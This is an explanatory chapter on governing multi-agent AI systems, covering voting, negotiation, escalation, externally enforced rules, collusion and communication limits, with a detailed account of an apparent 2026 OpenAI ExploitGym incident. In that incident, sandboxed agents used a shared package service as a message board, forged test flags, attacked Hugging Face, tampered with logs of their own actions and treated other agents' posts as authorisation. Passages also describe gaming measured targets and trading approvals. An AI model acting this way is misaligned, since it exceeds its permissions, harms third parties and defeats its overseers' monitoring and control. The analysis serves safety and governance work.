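The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, so every message between agents left fewer tokens for the task. An owner who can pay for more tokens might lose less by coordinating agents. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This suggests that as models get stronger, fewer tasks will benefit from using several agents.

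An orchestrator also becomes more of a bottleneck as its team grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, on app-building tasks, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and found that one of Google's weaker models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. They also found that capable sub-agents mattered more than a capable orchestrator.

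None of these teams had conflicting orders, since every agent was working towards the same answer. The study therefore shows the overhead of having an orchestrator check and combine work, but not whether an orchestrator settles conflicts between finance and legal well.

### Voting

Suppose the shop asks five agents whether the banned supplier's new lamps are safe. Each agent is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three agents are:

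- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of different sets of agents that could be the right ones. The total is the probability that the vote is right, about 84%. With 25 such agents, it would be 98%.

If agents that are each right 70% of the time all make the same errors, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time, whether there are five agents or five hundred. If five such agents share an answer on half the questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right about 77% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is wrong more often than right. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

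Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, because they have the same training and usually the same instructions and documents. The dining philosophers deadlocked for a similar reason, since they all acted alike. Chance variation makes the copies' outputs differ somewhat, but it doesn't remove a mistaken belief that all the copies hold.

Different models share errors too. In a study that Reid and colleagues cite, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time.

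A unanimous vote is stronger evidence when the agents' errors are independent. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a 5–0 verdict is right almost 99% of the time. If they instead share every error, all their verdicts are 5–0 and 30% of those verdicts are wrong. An owner who reads "all five reviewers approved" in a log can't tell these cases apart without testing the reviewers on questions with known answers.

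Kim and colleagues got little benefit from the obvious remedy of mixing models. They tried 13 mixed teams on web research. With an orchestrator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. With debate, they scored 2 points higher, and the stronger model accounted for most of that gain. They also cite work by Smit and co-authors in which debate did not reliably beat asking one agent several times and taking its most common answer.

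Debating agents may also never reach agreement. Contradictions between agents made up a median of 2.3% of their written reasoning in successful runs and 8.1% in failed runs. The disagreement may not have caused the failures, since hard tasks could produce both.

Voting is a poor way to settle a conflict between goals, even if the agents are independent. Votes can approximate the answer to a factual question, such as whether a lamp is safe, but it is up to the shop to decide whether safety should outweigh price. If finance has three agents and legal has two, finance wins every vote, but legal can reverse the result by starting two more copies of its agents. If two companies share a system, each has to get one vote regardless of how many agents it runs, so they will tie whenever they disagree.

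### Negotiation

Two agents with different goals can look for a trade. The shop's agent might give up tonight's van in return for the first two spaces tomorrow. This can leave both owners better off than a ruling would, because each agent has information about its owner's deadlines that an outsider lacks. But each agent needs instructions on what it may concede. An agent told only to "get the parcels out tonight" has nothing to trade, while one told to "reach an agreement" may give away too much.

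The agents also have to keep their agreements, and the pairs in *CooperBench* often did not, even though their goals were compatible. This would presumably be harder if their goals conflicted. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) introduces Mindcraft, a platform on which language models control characters in Minecraft, and identifies communication as the main obstacle to collaboration even when agents share a goal. Performance fell by as much as 15% when the agents had to communicate detailed plans.

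Newer models may do better. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, giving them shared goals and tools for messaging each other. Noam Brown, who researches this at OpenAI, said it is very difficult to train. The article also raises the question of whether a stranger's agent on the open internet could get an agent trained to collaborate to work against its own user. In the warehouse, a habit of cooperating would help the furniture seller as much as the shop, or more if the seller's agent bargains harder.

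Owners therefore need to decide beforehand what each agent may offer in a negotiation, how many messages it may send, and what happens if time runs out. Without a default outcome, two agents can keep exchanging proposals until it is too late to act on them.

### When nobody sets a rule

The autumn 2026 Minecraft trial with the "sole fertilizer operator" shows how a group may behave when its owner doesn't say who decides. Two start-up labs, Y Combinator Labs and Olam Labs, gave all 50 agents a single instruction, to build a thriving civilisation. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, could message one another and shared a folder for plans. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that the researchers assigned no roles and set up no government.

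The agents almost immediately acquired a leader, Ada, because she came first in the directory and not because of any ability. The agents were copies of one model reading the same list, and 46 of the other 49 sent her their first direct message. She received 616 direct messages in three hours and began to decide on buildings, storage and jobs. Other agents asked her permission before they acted.

Monsters then appeared at nightfall, and 22 characters died in the first 20 minutes, according to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*. Characters that died lost only their equipment and came straight back to life, but the colony became very cautious. Ada later ordered the others to stay in lit shelters until they got a short, safe task. With so many of them indoors, food ran low, so the agents created jobs for managing it. One kept a register of who was hungry and which chest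 held which fish. Some asked permission to remove grass. An agent named Bram asked eleven others for string to make a fishing rod, gave up asking and killed a spider to get it, and was then too hungry to walk to the water.

The roast chicken episode shows how a rule can extend beyond its purpose. Ada threw the chicken to a hungry agent, but a third agent picked it up and ate it. The colony held a review without assigning blame and ruled that food must go into chests labelled with names. The word "throw" had appeared in seven messages before the incident and appeared in 125 afterwards, 85 of which were warnings. The agents sent about 5,900 messages in all and did not build a thriving civilisation.

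The trial can't support a general lesson about hierarchy. As Berliner Zeitung points out, it was one run with one model. The researchers had no second colony with an assigned leader, a written list of priorities or peaceful nights to compare it with, so the caution may have come from the deaths, the vague instruction or the model itself. The rush to message Ada is the firmest finding, because 46 of 49 agents are unlikely to have picked the same name by luck. Even so, another model might have read the directory differently.

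The same researchers also had teams of agents compete, and Tom's Hardware reports that GPT agents beat Claude agents 6–1 in a strategy game. The researchers described the GPT agents as a hive and the Claude agents as having one leader but making decisions democratically. They credited the hive style for the wins, but the teams ran on different models, so the cause could equally be a difference in skill. The result could also be chance, since the GPT side would win at least six of seven games about one time in sixteen if the teams were evenly matched. In another game, a bug stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed it and shared ways round it, while several Claude agents wrongly concluded that breaking blocks was impossible, an error that a vote among them would have confirmed.

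### Escalation to a human

An agent should escalate a conflict straight to a person when two instructions of equal rank can't both be met, when the choice would commit an owner to something irreversible, or when a ruling would exceed the orchestrator's authority. The order for the banned supplier's lamps meets all three conditions if the sale is final.

When an agent escalates a conflict, it should give the person enough information to decide. A message like "Conflict detected, please advise" leaves a manager to reconstruct the case. A better message would explain that finance wants the lowest price but legal has banned the cheapest supplier, and that the alternative costs £600 more and arrives four days later. It would also state that the agent will buy nothing unless it hears back by Friday. The agent should pause only the disputed order and continue with everything else. Whatever it does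 without a reply must also be safe, because a person who can answer only so many requests will miss some.

The person must also have the authority to decide. A warehouse manager can choose between two vans but can't waive the legal team's ban, and in a dispute between two companies, neither company's manager can decide for both. Once the right person has answered, the shop can add the decision to its ranking so the agents don't ask the same question again.

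## Rules enforced outside the agents

A ranking of instructions settles a conflict only if the agents follow it. When the web shop writes "never order from this supplier" into its purchasing agent's instructions, the agent can still place the order, because the ban is only text in the model's context. The shop could instead change its ordering software to reject every order to that supplier. The order then fails even if the agent overlooks the ban, misreads it or accepts a sales agent's argument against it. This is external enforcement, in which software that the agents cannot change applies the rule.

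Cursor's trial of locks showed the weakness of the first method, since some of its agents edited the shared task file without taking the lock. In *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, experts told CBS News that swarms could ignore their prompts. Even rare lapses add up in a large group. If agents break a written rule in 1% of the actions where it applies, the chance of at least one violation is about 18% over 20 such actions. Over 500, it is more than 99%, and the expected number of violations is five.

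Written rules are still useful alongside enforced ones. An agent that has read that a supplier is banned can look for another at once, instead of finding out when its order is rejected.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose the shop lets its customer-service agents refund up to £50 on their own. A manager must approve refunds above £50 and up to £200, and no agent may refund more than £200. The refunds on an order may not add up to more than the customer paid.

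A customer writes that a £120 lamp arrived cracked, and the agent decides to refund £80. The model cannot move money itself, so it produces a tool call, a short structured text that names the refund tool and gives the order number, the amount and the reason. Another program has to carry out the call, and the shop checks the call against its policy before it reaches that program.

The check first confirms that the parameters make sense, for example that the amount is positive. It then looks up the order in the shop's records to find what the customer paid and what the shop has already refunded. It should not take these figures from the agent, which may have them wrong. Finally, it applies the limits and allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a manager.

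| Proposed refund | Customer paid | Already refunded | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | £120 | £0 | Allow |
| £80 | £120 | £0 | Hold for a manager |
| £80 | £120 | £60 | Refuse, since only £60 is left |
| £250 | £400 | £0 | Refuse, since it exceeds £200 |

For the cracked lamp, the software stores the exact call and asks a manager to approve it. If the manager approves, the software runs the stored call, so the agent cannot change the amount in between. It also repeats the check just before paying, in case another agent has refunded the same order during the wait. When the software refuses a call, it tells the agent why, so the agent can propose a smaller refund or explain the limit to the customer.

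The check protects the shop only if every payment passes through it. An agent that has the password for the payment service can bypass the check and send money directly, so only the checking software should have that password. The agents also must not be able to edit the limits. This is easy to get wrong in a coding swarm, where the limits may be a few lines in the codebase the agents are rewriting. If the shop's records are offline, the check should hold the refund instead of guessing.

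Running many agents adds a timing problem. Say £60 is left to refund on an order, and two agents each propose £45 at the same moment. If the software runs both checks before it makes either payment, both pass and the shop pays out £90. To prevent this, the software has to approve each refund and set the money aside in a single step, so that only £15 is left when it checks the second refund.

### Access limits in a working system

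Hugging Face's *Building Moon Bot* (2026) describes this kind of enforcement in an agent for the company's staff. Moon Bot answers questions in Slack, a workplace chat service, and can read the company's code, logs and production databases. It isn't a swarm, but it runs many sessions in parallel, one for each conversation, and its users have different rights to the data.

Moon Bot looks up each person's existing access rights and assigns one of three tiers. Any employee can ask about code, the second tier adds the logs, and only the third adds the user database. Hugging Face enforces these limits by giving each tier its own account on the underlying machine, with its own credentials, rather than relying only on a prompt. A session in the lowest tier has no password for the user database, so no prompt can make it use one. If Moon Bot can't read the access rights, it puts everybody in the lowest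 tier.

For several outside services, even a session in the right tier never receives the real password. The session sends its request to a small program on the same machine, which adds the password and forwards the request. One of these programs accepts only one kind of query. When Moon Bot proposes a change to the company's code, a tool outside the session gets a short-lived permission and submits the change, keeping the permission out of the model's reach.

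Some of Moon Bot's other safeguards are weaker. Suspicious commands trigger a Slack alert before they run, which helps only if somebody reacts. Another tool lets the model report attempts to manipulate it, but this works only if the model detects them.

Hugging Face acknowledges that a manipulated session can still query any data its access tier allows, although it can't steal the passwords. The access limits apply regardless of a query's purpose. Hugging Face's account explains the design but doesn't report any tests of it against attack.

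### Older theories of rules for agents

Researchers studied rules for groups of software agents long before language models. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes one approach, the social law, which is a set of restrictions that a designer chooses before the agents start. Each restriction forbids an action whenever a certain condition holds, such as entering a junction while another robot is in it.

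A law has to prevent clashes without making the agents' work impossible. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if every agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. They assume that all the agents obey it. In one of their examples, robots sharing a grid avoid collisions because the law keeps them all moving along a single winding one-way route, left on some rows and right on others. A robot that wants the cell just behind it may have to go round almost the whole grid, which takes nearly 100 moves on a 10 by 10 grid. Better traffic laws exist, but Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is computationally hard in general.

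Electronic institutions add the enforcement. Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues (2001), in *On the formal specification of electronic institutions*, modelled theirs on a Spanish fish market. The institution defines roles such as buyer and auctioneer, and divides the business into scenes such as registration, auction and payment. For each scene, it specifies who may send which messages and when. Later software for running such institutions gives every agent a "governor", a program through which all its messages pass. If an agent bids before it has registered, its governor blocks the bid.

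Fish markets have a fixed procedure, which much of an agent swarm's work does not. Law-governed interaction, which Minsky and Ungureanu describe in *Law-governed interaction* (2000), needs only a law about messages. Each agent has a controller, a trusted program that passes on its messages and keeps a small record about it. The law is a function:

(event, record) → ruling

For the shop, the event might be an agent's attempt to send a £30 refund, and the record might show that the agent has £100 left to spend today. The ruling would be to forward the request and reduce the record to £70. After two more £30 refunds, the record stands at £10, so the controller blocks a fourth. Each controller needs only its own agent's record to make a ruling, so thousands of controllers can apply one law without routing every message through a central program.

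### Preventing a violation or punishing it

Jones and Sergot, in *On the characterisation of law and computer systems* (1993), distinguish making violations impossible, which they call regimentation, from letting agents break a rule and then responding. A library with a six-book limit can refuse to lend a seventh book, or it can lend the book and charge a fine. Regimentation suits the refund limit because the software can recognise a violation before it happens and an agent has no good reason to override the limit. But regimentation also blocks justified exceptions that the designer didn't foresee, and it can't prevent violations that show up only afterwards, in a pattern of behaviour.

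Collusion between sellers is of that second sort. Suppose two firms can each sell both lamps and chairs, which cost £10 each to make. Both are Cournot markets, where each firm chooses how many to sell and the price in pounds is 100 minus the total number sold. If the firms compete in both markets, each sells 30 lamps and 30 chairs at £40 apiece and earns £1,800. If one sells only lamps and the other only chairs, each sells 45 at £55 and earns £2,025, and buyers pay 37.5% more per item. Checking individual orders would not prevent this, because no single sale breaks a rule and a firm may stay out of a market.

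*Institutional AI* (2026) uses a market of this type to test ways of governing agents. In the "ungoverned" version, the agents maximise profit without any safety constraints. In the "constitutional" version, every prompt contains a fixed text that forbids collusion and dividing up the market, but nothing enforces it. (The name has no connection with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method.) In the "institutional" version, software monitors the agents and penalises them according to a governance graph, a public scheme of the statuses an agent can have: clear, under review, penalised and rehabilitated. Each round, every agent receives a notice with its current status, the categories of behaviour that the software monitors, a reminder of the penalties and advice on how to recover.

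The study looks for two signs of collusion, specialisation and concentration. It measures specialisation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example, a competing firm that sells 30 of each product scores 0, and a firm that sells 45 of one and none of the other scores 1. It measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. Two equal competitors give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a single seller gives 1.

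Neither number proves collusion. If each firm can make one product for £10 and the other for £40, and the cheaper product is different for each, then each will sell 40 units of its cheaper product and 10 of the other without colluding. That gives a specialisation score of 0.6 and a concentration score of 0.68. *Institutional AI* therefore tests for an excess in each measure. An enforcement system that relies on these measures needs a good estimate of the scores honest competition would produce, or it will penalise firms that specialise only because their costs differ.

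The penalties also have to be large enough to make collusion unprofitable on average. In the first example, dividing the market gains each firm £225 a round. If the software detects this in one round out of four, the fine has to exceed £900. Unlike the threat of dismissal, a fine can deter an agent instructed to maximise profit, because it counts as a loss. This works only if the agent is still running when the fine arrives.

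The comparison between the two governed versions doesn't isolate the effect of penalties. The institutional agents face penalties and also get a new notice every round, while the constitutional agents get the same text throughout, so a difference in behaviour could come from the notices. A fourth version, with notices but no penalties, would separate the two explanations.

### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

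A check that judges each action by itself can allow a series of actions that the owner would not have allowed as a whole. If refunds over £50 need a manager's approval, four refunds of £45 on one £200 order all pass, and the customer gets £180 without that approval. This can happen without any agent intending it, if the customer complains four times and reaches a different agent each time.

The shop can base the limit on the running total for each order instead. But agents can also issue store credit, discount codes and free replacements, each through its own tool, so the total has to cover all of them. A daily budget for the whole swarm is even harder to enforce. A single program that handles every request and keeps the total can become a bottleneck. Minsky's controllers avoid this because each keeps its own record, but then the shop has to divide the budget beforehand. If it splits £1,000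 a day equally among 20 agents, each gets £50, and an agent may have to refuse a fair refund of £60 even when the other 19 have spent nothing.

The order of actions can also matter. The shop may want to let an agent read customers' addresses and email suppliers, but not email a supplier after reading the addresses. Software can enforce this by recording what each agent has read. But in a swarm, one agent can copy the addresses into a shared note and another can email the note to a supplier, without either breaking the rule. To prevent this, the software would have to label the note as containing customer data and pass the label on to every agent that opens it. After a busy day, most of the swarm may carry the label, leaving hardly any agents able to email a supplier.

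Some rules can't be enforced this way. *Enforceable security policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses programs that watch a system step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. It shows that such programs can enforce only rules whose violation is recognisable at some definite point, such as "never refund more than the customer paid". They can't enforce "every complaint eventually gets an answer", because at any moment the answer may still come. If the shop replaces that rule with a 48-hour deadline, software can detect a missed deadline, but halting the agent still leaves the customer without an answer.

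### Meeting the condition but not its purpose

Software can enforce a rule exactly without achieving the rule's purpose. Suppose the web shop lets its coding agents merge a change only if two other agents have approved it and the change meets a performance threshold. Each agent may have at most two open requests, and none may have administrator access to the server.

Software can enforce the ban on administrator access well because it only has to check whether an account has administrator rights, whatever the agent's reasons for wanting them. The approval rule is less secure because agents can trade approvals.

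An approval requirement is meant to ensure that someone other than the author has checked a change and found it sound. Software can't observe the check, so it counts approvals. If an honest reviewer wrongly passes a faulty change 20% of the time, two such reviewers working independently will both pass it only 4% of the time. Two reviewers who have agreed to approve all of the author's changes in exchange for approval of their own will pass it every time. The software records two approvals in either case.

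Banning any two agents from approving each other's work would not solve this. If 20 honest agents each submit ten changes, and two reviewers are picked at random for each change, about 45% of all pairs will review each other's work by chance, so the ban would block much honest work. It would also miss a ring of three, in which each agent approves the next one's changes.

A better rule is to have software assign reviewers at random, so that agents can't choose them. If it picks two from the other 19 agents, a member of a four-agent ring gets two of its partners less than 2% of the time. This makes trades hard to carry out without the software having to detect them. It doesn't make reviewers careful, however, and if all the agents run on one model, they may all miss the same fault.

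The limit on open requests keeps one agent from flooding the reviewers with proposals. But if it applies to each agent separately, and agents can start sub-agents, an orchestrator with ten sub-agents can have 20 more requests open without exceeding it. To limit the flow of work, an owner has to count requests across the whole group that an orchestrator controls.

A performance threshold has the advantage that software can measure the result instead of counting opinions about it. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study that shows the value of measuring results. The study's 936 agents spent 12 weeks producing one scientific paper each and criticising one another's work. When the agents evaluated only the text of the papers, they often overlooked errors in the code behind the experiments. In the final week, one of the laboratories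 set up a journal run by agents, where running the code and data exposed flaws that reviews of the text had missed.

An agent can meet a measured target without doing what the shop wants. If the shop requires every change to make its search page faster, an agent can comply with code that returns fewer lamps. If the shop then adds a test for missing lamps, the next change may return all of them in a useless order. Each added test brings the requirement closer to what the shop wants, but the shop can only test for failures that somebody has anticipated.

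The refund rule has the same gap. The shop intends to refund only goods that arrived damaged, but the check relies on a field where the agent has written "damaged". The software can require a photograph and confirm that a file is attached. A model or a person has to judge whether the picture shows a cracked lamp and whether it is the lamp the shop sold.

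## Which agents may communicate, and what happened when isolation failed

Suppose one of the shop's agents copies customer addresses into a note and another emails the note to a supplier. This leak can happen only if both agents have access to the note, so the shop could stop it by preventing the two agents from sharing notes. This is also external enforcement, but it limits the links between agents instead of the actions each may take.

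### Ways to limit contact

The strictest arrangement puts every agent in its own sandbox, a virtual computer with no connection to the others, so one agent's errors can't reach the rest. This doesn't hinder agents with unrelated jobs, but agents on the same project can't warn one another or see what their partners are building.

A contact list is less strict. Software delivers a message only if the sender and recipient are an approved pair. If one of twenty agents is the orchestrator and the others may write only to it, the list has 19 pairs instead of 190. Cursor's planners and workers had a similar arrangement. But information can still spread through approved pairs. If the agent that reads addresses can write to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator can write to the agent that emails suppliers, the addresses can get out in two steps. So the shop has to check whole paths through the list,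 not just pairs. It could break this path by letting the first agent send the orchestrator only an order number.

Controlled shared memory is a store of notes that agents share. Software controls which agents may read or write each part and records who wrote each entry. It can also restrict what an entry contains. A status field with four permitted values carries at most two bits of information each time an agent changes it, while 200 characters of free text can hold a password or an order.

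These limits cover only the links the designer knows about. Agents can communicate through anything that one can change and another can observe, such as ticket titles or the test server's log. They can do this without planning to, for example when one agent finds a note that another left for itself. Even a service that agents use only for downloads can link them if it shows one agent what another has requested. Separate sandboxes therefore isolate agents only if the services they can reach also keep the agents apart.

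### How OpenAI's isolated agents found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a security test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. It intended them to work alone and gave them separate sandboxes without direct internet access. But the sandboxes installed software through a shared service, Artifactory, which agents could write to as well as read from.

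Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's own technical report. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

According to OpenAI, the agents first used Artifactory as a message board two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which wiped the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

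The main board began when an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents broke in by combining leaked passwords with previously unknown software flaws. They ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Some also tampered on a small scale with the records of their own actions.

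The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Many attacked Hugging Face to look for information about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

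### How one agent came to direct hundreds

Nobody appointed a leader. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. The newcomer had a much larger budget left than the founder, so the founder handed over its findings for the newcomer to continue the work.

This successor noticed that many agents were duplicating one another's work and began assigning them separate parts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often delegated parts of their work to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Like Ada in the Minecraft colony, it had no authority from any owner. Its advantages were that it had the founder's notes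 and more time than most other agents.

The successor also appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments for the group that could ruin the individual tasks OpenAI had given them. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent then appears to have run the experiment.

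The successor played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face. JAN183411, the first agent to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, became one of several coordinators there. Since an agent could gain influence by producing a useful result, removing one coordinator would probably not have stopped the group.

### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

The agents developed their own norms to avoid undoing one another's work, but no software enforced them. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to reject a proposed action, and STOP to call off work in progress. An "owner" on the board was the agent in charge of a shared item, not a person accountable for it.

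Agreements between agents sometimes worked much like a lease on a lock, which expires if the holder doesn't renew it. One team had agreed that only one agent would write to a certain shared file. The file disappeared, and its owner stopped answering. A teammate with a backup weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing, looked at what another agent had done in a similar case, and announced a countdown to restoring the file. Nobody objected, so it went ahead. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate and held off writing.

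In other cases, the rules broke down. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and treated their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its HOLD. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a complaint from the board that another agent was blocking a shared queue and had ignored requests to pause.

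The board also had no way to verify who had written a message. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name, which triggered an unintended action. The agents responded by signing some messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key wrote the message, but not that the writer has any right to give orders. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

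More seriously, agents took permission from the board when only their owner could give it. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because attacking Hugging Face went beyond what its user had asked for. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, treating the message as authorisation. Under the chain of command in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, such a message shouldn't have counted as an instruction. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent with stolen credentials for a cloud service decided it was free to see what the credentials gave access to because nobody had posted a HOLD on the board.

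One veto did prevent a further intrusion. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent complied. The agent that vetoed the email had itself found the Hugging Face passwords and shared them with the board.

### Why agents joined, and which refused

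Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons 100 agents joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared machines or passwords | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
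| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, orders from other agents mattered less than the problem and the false belief about the scorer that nearly all the agents shared. Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

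During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board and had been there for at least four hours before it started. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Most agents on the board had found it while looking for a way to cheat, so the figure doesn't show how likely an ordinary agent would be to join.

A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes some that read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. It also reports that others took destructive action to stop transfers of private data. Another agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Neither account gives the number of refusals. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

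No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others thought there was nobody to tell because no user was present. None looked for a way to report. Some took their concerns to the board instead, and one asked it for urgent containment after finding a private key in a log. Experiments in which agents report one another give them a way to do it, but it is unclear whether the agents in the transcripts would have used one.

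### How the attack ended

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut the agents down but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July.

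OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the attack while it was happening. On 19 July, staff began investigating after an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. The same day, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, staff disabled 311 repositories that carried the message board, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents.

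OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using a message board to move through the network, but decided the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board, and testing resumed two days after the outage triggered an investigation.

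### How far the incident generalises

The test was unusual in several ways. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board.

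OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It had left out the standard instructions and automatic reviews that its customers' agents get, and the software that monitors models' reasoning was not running during this test.

The incident therefore can't show how often a customer's agents would behave this way. In preliminary tests afterwards, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. That might not be enough for a large swarm, because a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent started the board.

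Other findings apply more widely. About 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though here it had fewer safeguards. The note of 12 May came from a task that depended on a protein database, not from a hacking test. Any company can accidentally give an agent a task made impossible by a missing file, and many companies have agents that share a service they can write to.

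OpenAI thinks its models learned to seek out other agents because it had trained them to collaborate through an official messaging tool. Such training may therefore make agents harder to isolate. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

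### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The company and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report apart from a general description of the terms, and it allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

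OpenAI, the company under investigation, decided what the investigators could examine and publish. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but they saw just one transcript from before 7 July. As a result, the account of the missed warnings in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which is a serious gap for anyone judging how well the company supervised its agents.

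The investigators accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some decisions during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying and made errors that took time to discover. The investigators can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

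Despite these limits, Wijk and colleagues consider the investigation an excellent precedent, and the repeat visits support that view. Their first transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI provided more, bringing coverage to over 90%. The larger set also revealed that agents had tampered with records, which the investigators had missed earlier. Outsiders could not have reconstructed the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's cooperation, whatever the law requires companies to disclose. I trust the report more on how the agents organised themselves than on how OpenAI managed them.

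### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. According to its August report, high-risk code must now run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services these sandboxes can still reach. These changes address the original weakness more directly than telling agents not to communicate would.

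OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and evaluation that involves tools. Severe alerts summon staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is much faster than the response in July, but at the pace of the board's first three hours, agents could still post about 200 messages in 30 minutes. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown when staff don't respond, and on clearer rules about who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

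CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue the goals it intended) as much as a failure of security. The company is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

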